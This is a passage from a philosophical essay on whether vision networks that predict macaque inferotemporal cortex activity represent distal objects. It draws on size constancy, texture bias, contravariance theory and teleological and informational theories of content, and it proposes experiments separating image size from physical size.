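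IT neurons can also keep their preference for a shape when brightness, texture or motion defines it, according to *Feature integration and object representations along the dorsal stream visual hierarchy*. They respond more to some image changes than to others of equal physical magnitude. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* cites work by Kayaert and colleagues on nonaccidental properties, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. A straight edge looks straight from any viewpoint, but how curved a curved edge looks depends on the viewpoint. A neuron that is more sensitive to the difference between straight and curved than to differences in the degree of curvature is responding to an image feature, but that feature is a fairly reliable sign of the object's real shape.

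Khandhadia and colleagues note in their discussion that some IT neurons prefer objects at a particular tilt relative to gravity and the surrounding scene rather than to the retina. They also cite contrary evidence from the same AF face patch, where responses to faces can depend more on small local features than on the whole face. A neuron could track a face's physical size and still detect the face from a few such features.

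### Texture-like representation

People are very sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged, and would notice at once if a cup's handle were inside its rim. If category-selective areas of visual cortex underlie this ability, they should respond differently to intact and rearranged objects. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) tested this with natural images of objects and synthesized images that contained similar features in scrambled arrangements. Activity in these areas did not distinguish the natural images from the scrambled ones in the way it should if the areas support object perception.

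One common way to describe texture mathematically shows what such a code would lose. If $F_i(p)$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $p$, the description records how often two features occur together, averaged over all $P$ positions:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Shuffling the positions does not change $T$. The description can still separate cups from dogs, because glaze and fur contain different features, but it doesn't specify whether the handle is attached to the side of the cup. A code can therefore work well for categorization even if it represents objects poorly as connected wholes.

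*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* (2024) reports recordings from macaque IT neurons responding to new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. The neurons were tuned to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode. When the analysis used IT activity to decide which of two pictures matched a sample, it consistently chose the one with the same texture over the one with the same shape. Neural networks showed about the same bias, so they resemble IT in a preference that people's judgements about objects usually don't show.

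IT neurons could prefer texture and still represent objects. Fur belongs to the cat as much as its outline does, and a neuron that responded to fur whatever the lighting or viewing angle would be tracking a distal property, meaning a property of the object rather than of the image. The insensitivity to arrangement is a bigger problem for the view that IT represents objects, because a cup with its handle inside the rim is a different object.

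These results are compatible with position and size being accurately readable from IT activity, because a fitted readout can find a small amount of relevant activity that a comparison of whole activity patterns would miss. The monkey study suggests that IT could also supply the features while later processing works out how they fit together. *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (Jagadeesh, 2022) proposes that attention and the task select and combine the features that perception needs. In that case, even a perfect copy of IT would leave out part of what people use to see objects.

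### What brief, flat pictures can test

The standard pictures used to study IT can test tolerance but not size constancy, because they don't indicate how far away an object is. Iván Felipe Rodríguez and colleagues propose testing networks on tolerance to scale, but this wouldn't test size constancy either unless the pictures also indicated distance.

Ordinary photographs, such as those in the recordings by Papale and colleagues, contain coherent scenes, but real cups are nearly all about the same size. A network could therefore appear to track physical size by recognizing a cup and using the learned usual size of cups, without estimating size from the scene. Testing whether it estimates size or recalls it requires cups of unusual sizes at known distances.

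The standard IT recordings also count spikes only until 170 milliseconds after a picture appears, and an average over this early window can miss changes in how neurons respond or blur them together. In the AF face patch, the preference for extreme sizes first emerged about 150 milliseconds after the face appeared and was complete only after 250. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that face-selective neurons in macaque IT begin with a general code suited to detecting faces, then switch together to one suited to telling individuals apart. Because the animals only look at the pictures, the recordings also provide little evidence about how a task changes the information that the rest of the brain uses from IT.

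Longer recordings would not be enough for networks that receive a single flat picture. If a head doubles in both size and distance, its image in one eye stays essentially the same. Without a surrounding scene, only the difference between the two eyes' images shows the change. An ordinary image-recognition network would therefore respond almost identically to all nine heads of equal image size, but most of the AF neurons in the experiment responded differently to them.

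## From brain alignment to the representation of distal objects

Suppose a network predicted IT better than any other. An argument that it represents cups and faces, and not merely patterns in photographs, could run like this:

1. IT represents distal objects.
2. The network's activity predicts IT activity well.
3. Anything that predicts IT activity this well represents what IT represents.
4. Therefore, the network represents distal objects.

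The conclusion follows from the three premises, but all of them are open to doubt. The weakest is the step from prediction to shared content. A neural score measures how closely two sets of responses correlate. The content of a response, meaning what it represents, may also depend on what causes the response and how the rest of the system uses it, and the score measures neither.

### What IT represents and how much of it networks predict

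Some IT neurons probably represent some properties of distal objects. Most neurons in the AF face patch followed a head's physical size more closely than its image size, but other results suggest that high-level visual cortex is largely insensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. For the argument to hold, the responses that the network predicts must also be the ones that represent distal properties. The standard IT recordings can't show this for physical size, because the pictures used don't indicate distance.

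Some philosophers doubt that there is a deep fact about what IT represents. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* describes Frances Egan's view that many things in the environment vary with activity in a face-selective area, and that scientists choose the one, such as faces, that best suits their purposes. She calls such attributions of content a "gloss" on the theory, not part of it. If she is right, asking whether a network shares IT's content is mostly asking whether the same description is useful for both. The paper defends the opposite view for some areas of cognitive science, where it holds that content is part of the explanation. The AF neurons look like a good candidate for such a case.

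The best networks explain roughly half of the variance in the standard IT recordings. If IT neurons are sensitive to physical size, the variance due to that sensitivity could lie entirely in the half that the networks don't explain. A network could then be a good model of how IT responds to texture without capturing how it responds to size at all.

### Why a hard task might force a shared solution

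The early networks were trained to label photographs, not to match neurons, yet their activity predicted activity in IT. This is the best reason to think that a network that predicts neural activity also shares content with the brain. The philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins explain the networks' success with the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer kinds of system can do it, and the more alike any two successful systems will be. One task is harder than another, in this sense, if every system that solves the first also solves the second. Networks with very little in common can tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories across changes in position, lighting and viewpoint. If evolution and training both had to produce systems that solve a problem like that, those systems may use much the same features.

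Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, had already worked out an account of when the parts of a model correspond to the parts of a mechanism in the brain. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the informal principle into theorems. They call two networks $A$ and $B$ weakly aligned at layer $\ell$ if a linear map and a constant shift convert the activity of one into that of the other:

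$$z^B_\ell(x)=T_\ell\,z^A_\ell(x)+a_\ell\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ in }\Omega$$

Here $z_\ell(x)$ is the layer's activity for input $x$ before the nonlinear step, and $\Omega$ is the set of task inputs. This is roughly what a perfect neural predictivity score would mean if $B$ were a brain. Strong alignment also requires each unit in $A$ to have its own counterpart in $B$, identical except perhaps in scale.

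Their first result is that, for a hard task, weak alignment brings strong alignment with it. They measure hardness by $m_\ell$, the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity layer $\ell$ has to use to do the task to a given standard. If the layer has $d_\ell$ units, and the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then, under some conditions on how the networks use their units,

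$$\text{share of matched units}\;\ge\;\frac{m_\ell}{d_\ell}$$

If the task requires 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% of the units have exact counterparts in the other network. This is because a unit that sets negative values to zero puts a kink in the network's response where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't smooth out a kink, so the kinks in both networks must be in the same places.

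The second result explains why the layers should be aligned. If two networks match at a late layer and neither has redundant units, they also match at each earlier layer in turn, except for rare combinations of weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether real brains and trained networks are minimal in this sense, and whether training tends to avoid the rare exceptions. They speculate that brains are close to minimal because spare neurons use energy.

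Even if all the conditions held, the theorems would not show that a network represents distal objects, because they cover only the inputs in $\Omega$. Two networks can agree on every photograph in the task and differ on pictures outside it. Similarly, robust ImageNet classifiers often assign different labels to images designed to make such classifiers disagree.

The task matters even more, because solutions converge on what the task demands. A network that only has to label a photograph "cup" gains little from registering whether the cup is 10 or 40 cm tall. A monkey has to pick things up and jump between branches, so its brain has to get physical size roughly right somewhere. Convergence therefore gives good reason to expect a recognition network to share the brain's recognition features, but little reason to expect it to share size constancy. The argument for shared size constancy would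 be stronger for a network trained to control a hand that grasps unfamiliar objects at different distances, since it is hard to see how such a network could succeed without combining image size with distance.

### Decodable information and used information

A network unit that predicts a neuron's activity doesn't necessarily represent what the neuron represents. The light sensor on a street lamp predicts fairly well whether people nearby would say that it is evening, but its function is to respond to low light. During a solar eclipse, it switches the lamp on while people still say it is noon. Predicting their judgement on ordinary days doesn't give the sensor the content of that judgement. A unit and the neuron it predicts can also differ in function. The neuron's activity feeds processes that guide looking, reaching and remembering, whereas the unit's activity may be used only to choose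 among a thousand labels.

Neuroscientists make a closely related inference. They often train a simple linear classifier to tell from brain activity which stimulus a person saw, and if it succeeds, many conclude that the activity represents the difference between the stimuli. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, because decoding tests only whether the activity carries information. On their working definition, an internal state is a representation only if it also plays a role in the system because of the information it carries.

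They show the gap in V1, where researchers already know a lot about what the neurons do. Classifiers can decode the orientation of a grating from fMRI activity in V1, yet an fMRI voxel is usually too coarse to pick out the columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation. The classifier may instead be using slight sampling biases, biases in the way V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. The area from which a feature is easier to decode is also evidently not always the one specialized for processing it. In another fMRI experiment, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, which is specialized for motion.

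Failure to decode information from a brain region is also unreliable evidence that the region lacks it. Single neurons in the anterior face patches of macaques carry a lot of information about whose face the animal is looking at, but researchers failed to decode identity from fMRI responses in the same patches.

In an experiment by Mark Williams and colleagues, shape categories could be decoded from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex. In the lateral occipital cortex alone, decoding worked on trials people got right and failed on trials they got wrong. This suggests that people's answers depended on the lateral occipital activity. Ritchie and colleagues think such links to behaviour help but are not enough to show that the brain uses the information decoded from an area, because activity there may only correlate with information that another area uses. They recommend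 testing a model of how the observer's brain activity leads to behaviour. For example, people categorize an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the boundary between two categories, as a standard model of decisions predicts.

The argument from IT scores is weaker than the decoder's dictum, because it infers content from a regression between two systems without testing whether either system uses what the regression finds. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* raises four further conceptual challenges to inferring content from activity patterns. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* adds a simulation in which binary representations of numbers could be decoded from decimal features, although the two systems write numbers differently. But binary and decimal numerals stand for the same numbers, so the simulation is better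 evidence that a successful mapping doesn't settle the format of a representation than that it doesn't settle the content.

But even shared content need not be distal. IT and the network might both respond to the glossy, curved surfaces that cups usually have in photographs. They would then share content, but that content might be a feature of the image. The premise that they share content therefore doesn't favor the view that the network represents distal objects. Combined with the evidence that IT codes objects largely by texture, the premise would instead suggest that the network does too.

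### What theories of content ask for

A neural score doesn't include a theory of what makes a state represent something else. Philosophers have proposed several such theories, which would require different kinds of evidence.

Burge's account is the most demanding about perception. He distinguishes perception from the mere registration of stimulation, such as an amoeba's sensitivity to light. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts a state as perceptual only if explaining it requires us to say that it can be accurate or inaccurate about the world. Constancies are his central evidence. He regards them as certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. To apply his test to a network, we would ask whether some state keeps indicating the same size or shape while the image changes a lot, and whether its mistakes make sense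 as mistakes about the object.

On Burge's account, vision proper represents only a limited range of properties, such as shape, colour and brightness. Representing something as a teacup takes capacities beyond the perceptual system. Labelling cups would therefore be a poor test of the perceptual capacities he has in mind, because a network could be excellent at naming objects without having them, or have them and still be bad at naming objects.

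Some philosophers deny that constancy is sufficient. A camera connected to a laser rangefinder can multiply image size by distance and display the right height for a cup anywhere in the room, but it seems generous to say it perceives the cup. A system might also show constancy by tracking some complicated property of the image that stays the same whenever the object does, rather than tracking the object itself. When the lighting changes, for instance, the ratios between the cone cell responses to neighbouring surfaces change little, so a system could show colour constancy by following those ratios.

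#### Information about the object and about the image

Informational theories start from correlation. In Fred Dretske's version, a signal carries the information that an object has a certain property only if the probability that the object has that property, given the signal, is 1. For a state to represent the object as having the property, it must also have the function of carrying that information.

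The trouble is that a state in a visual system carries information about the image too, and never less of it. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $X$ the image and $R$ the network's activity. The world affects the activity only through the image, so a basic theorem of information theory gives

$$I(R;W)\le I(R;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. A theory that picks out whatever $R$ carries most information about will therefore pick the image. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent informational theories still attribute content at the wrong distance, and that they don't fully explain how a representation can be wrong.

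Constancy helps to show that a unit represents a distal object, but it isn't enough. If a unit responds in the same way to a 10 cm cup at every distance, its activity reveals the cup's height but not the height of the image. But its activity also reveals that the image belongs to the large and messy set of images that produce that response. We still need a reason to say that the unit represents the cup's height rather than this set.

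Dretske's 1986 answer relies on learning. An animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, so over time there is no fixed set of stimuli for the state to stand for, and the only constant is the thing itself. This answer fits animals better than it fits most of the networks that researchers compare with IT, because those networks' weights stop changing after training, which fixes the set of images that activates a given unit.

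#### Functions

Teleological theories explain what a state represents by what the state is for. A heart both pumps and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the owners of earlier hearts survive. Neander applies this idea to perception in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). She holds that sensory systems have the function of producing inner changes that are caused by the things they refer to and are analogues of them. Activity that rises with the size of an object would be an analogue of its size. She argues that vision refers to the object rather than the light because it responds to light in order to respond to objects, not the other way round.

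Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that even Neander's theory does not secure distal content. His own version adds a requirement close to Burge's, that a constancy mechanism produce the state. Justin Garson objected and proposed a solution more like Dretske's, and Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied in defence of constancy. Burge, however, rejects attempts to reduce accuracy to biological function, since an animal might do better with a predator detector that goes off too often. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, argues that some of Burge's insights nevertheless belong in a teleological theory, and that Burge's own position may not be coherent without one.

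Nicholas Shea's theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), focuses on how a system succeeds at its task. Roughly, a state represents whatever it correlates with if that correlation directly explains the success. Suppose a robot's gripper opens to the right width because an inner state varies with the cup's diameter. The state also correlates with certain images, but that correlation helps only because the images go with cups of that diameter. So the diameter is the better candidate for what the state represents. On Shea's account, functions can come from learning as well as selection, so the theory extends naturally to trained networks.

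An ImageNet classifier has a better claim to represent distal objects on teleological theories than on Burge's. People labelled the training photographs according to what was in front of the camera, and training kept whatever helped the network match those labels. One could reasonably say that the "cup" unit has the function of responding to cups, which are distal objects, even though nothing in the network registers their size. Whether training on labels supplies the right kind of function is open to dispute, because the network only succeeds or fails at matching labels, not at anything involving a cup.

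| Theory | What ties a state to the object | What would count as evidence in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Burge | The state belongs to a capacity for constancy | The same response to the same size or shape across very different images |
| Dretske | The state has the function of carrying information about the object | Responses that follow the object more closely than any simple image feature |
| Neander | The system has the function of responding to the object | Training that rewarded responses to the object's own properties |
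| Schulte | A suitable function, together with a constancy mechanism | Constancy that training or selection favoured |
| Shea | Correlation with the object explains success at a task | Disabling the state ruins performance that depends on the object |

The last column doesn't include regression scores. Such a score could be indirect evidence for several of these conditions, if the brain met them and the network's match to the brain covered the relevant cases.

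*Mental Content* (Schulte, 2023) also covers structuralist theories, on which the relations between inner states have to mirror relations between the things they represent. Representational similarity analysis doesn't test this, because it compares a network with a brain. A structuralist would instead compare the network with the objects, for instance by checking whether cups of similar size produce similar activity when their images differ.

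### Two networks with equal IT scores

Imagine two networks that are identical except for one unit. In the image-size network, this unit follows the size of an object's image, $\theta$. In the true-size network, it follows the object's physical size, $S$. Since $\theta\approx S/D$, where $D$ is the distance,

$$\log S=\log\theta+\log D$$

The true-size network estimates $D$ from the scene, for example from how fine the pattern of a tablecloth looks around a cup.

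Suppose we score both networks on the standard IT recordings, which used images of objects floating on unrelated backgrounds. These images give the true-size network no usable cue to distance, so assume it uses the same typical distance for every image. Its estimate of $\log S$ is then $\log\theta$ plus a constant, which a regression with a constant term absorbs. The two networks therefore make the same predictions and get the same IT score, whatever the neural responses are.

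Testing size tuning directly wouldn't distinguish the two imaginary networks if the pictures gave no information about distance. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) reports that units in AlexNet and VGG-16 have a range of size-tuning widths quite similar to that of IT neurons. That finding concerns image size, so either network could reproduce it.

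A set of pictures in which size and distance vary independently would separate them. It could use the grid of nine sizes and nine distances from the face-patch experiment, with a realistic scene around each head so that a single flat picture indicates its distance. Sizes and distances both double across the grid in matching steps, so $\log S$ and $\log D$ have the same variance. Because they vary independently, $\log\theta$ has twice the variance of $\log S$, and a noiseless neuron whose response is proportional to $\log S$ would correlate with $\log\theta$ at $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

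| Pictures | Variance explained by the image-size unit | Variance explained by the true-size unit |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with no sign of distance | 100% | 100% |
| All 81 combinations of size and distance | 50% | 100% |
| The nine heads with equal image size | 0% | 100% |

The first row assumes that the neuron also falls back on a typical distance when the picture gives none.

An even more direct test is to keep the cup's pixels unchanged and redraw the table around it so that the cup appears four times as far away. The image-size unit's response shouldn't change, but the true-size unit should respond as it would to a cup four times as tall.

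A network could still produce this result by using an image feature, such as the height of the cup relative to the pattern on the tablecloth. The experimenter would therefore need to indicate distance in other ways too, such as with converging lines in one picture and a shadow or a familiar object in another. The test should also include sizes outside the training range, as well as cups of unusual sizes. In *Challenge of Spatial Cognition for Deep Learning* (2019), four networks learned from 2,400 simple images to say whether the brighter of two shapes was the larger. They were almost perfect on similar images, but the best reached only 86% on sizes outside the training range. That task involved image size alone, and the networks are old and had little training, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It does show how a network can appear to measure size until it is tested outside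 its training range.

Real units will rarely be pure cases. One could describe them with a single number $k$, by fitting the size that a unit's response indicates as

$$\hat S\propto\frac{S}{D^{\,k}}$$

where $k=1$ means image size and $k=0$ means true size. With $k=0.1$, moving a cup from half a metre to two metres would lower the indicated size by 13%. That is about what one might want from a humanlike network, because distant things look a little smaller to people as well.

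A fitted readout can make a network appear to have size constancy when it doesn't. Suppose the image-size network also has a unit that follows $\log D$. A regression can add the two units together and obtain $\log S$, although nothing in the network combines them. The network would then score 100% in every row of the table, because the experimenter's regression does the step that constancy requires. Information about size would be decodable from the network without being used by it. It is safer to look at single units or at the network's own output, and then to disable the supposed size unit. If the network also controls a gripper, disabling the unit should make the gripper open to the wrong width. If nothing changes, the unit carries information about size that the network doesn't use.

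### What an adversarial failure shows

Conversely, a network may represent more than pixels even if a faint pattern of pixel changes switches its answer from "cup" to "dog". People make striking perceptual errors too, and hardly anyone concludes that they represent nothing beyond the image on the retina.

The Ames room, for example, is built so that one far corner is much further from the viewer than the other, but through a peephole it looks like an ordinary rectangular room. Suppose someone 1.8 metres tall stands in the further corner, six metres away, and the viewer takes that corner to be three metres away. The person's image is as tall as that of someone 0.9 metres tall at three metres, and that is roughly how tall the person looks. Although the viewer gets the size wrong, the illusion is evidence of a capacity to represent size, because the viewer is combining image size with apparent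 distance, which gives the right answer in a normal room.

Coliva (2012) explains in a discussion of Burge that perceptual psychology uses the same laws for accurate perception and for illusion. The two often differ only in the external cause of the stimulation. Calling something an error in representation presupposes some content that is incorrect. If a network represented only a pattern of pixels, its response to an adversarial image might represent that pattern accurately and be a mistake only relative to the label that people expected.

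The IT recordings support the same conclusion. Changes that people can barely detect strongly alter the responses of IT sites, while neurons in one part of IT follow the physical size of heads. Nobody has tested both properties in the same neurons, but a neuron could follow size reliably across ordinary changes in distance and still change its response strongly when shown a pattern designed to disturb it.

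The Ames room illusion makes sense given the reasonable assumption that rooms are rectangular. It is much harder to say what assumption about the world would explain an adversarial error, such as a network classifying an image as a dog because of a faint, structureless pattern. On Burge's approach, this counts against the network, because a perceptual error should be explicable as a mistake about what is out there. The objection is not decisive, since we may not know which regularities in the training photographs the network relies on.

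Where the failure occurs also matters. If an attack changes the final label but barely affects a unit that indicates the object's size or shape, the fault lies in how the output layer uses the earlier activity. If the attack shifts the response of the size unit itself, that unit's constancy breaks down for changes in that direction. Human constancy has limits too, and people judge size poorly when they lose the cues to distance. The question is how far the capacity extends, and one image found by searching for the worst case is not a fair sample of that.

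Robustness doesn't show that a network represents distal objects, either. A unit that measures the height of a heavily blurred silhouette would barely change its output when individual pixels changed slightly. But it would give different values for the near cup and the distant cup, and the same value for the cup and the bucket.

Systematic failure is much more informative. If a unit's response to the same cup changes with the size of its image at every distance, even with clear distance cues, and the same happens with many other objects, then the unit tracks image size. If a network keeps naming whatever the surface texture suggests while the shape varies, its answer depends mostly on texture. Adversarial tests can also reveal systematic failure. Suppose that adding one faint pattern to photographs of cups, cars and houses made a network answer "dog" every time. The "dog" response would then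 depend on that pattern regardless of the object pictured, and the next step would be to measure how much of the pattern ordinary photographs of dogs contain.
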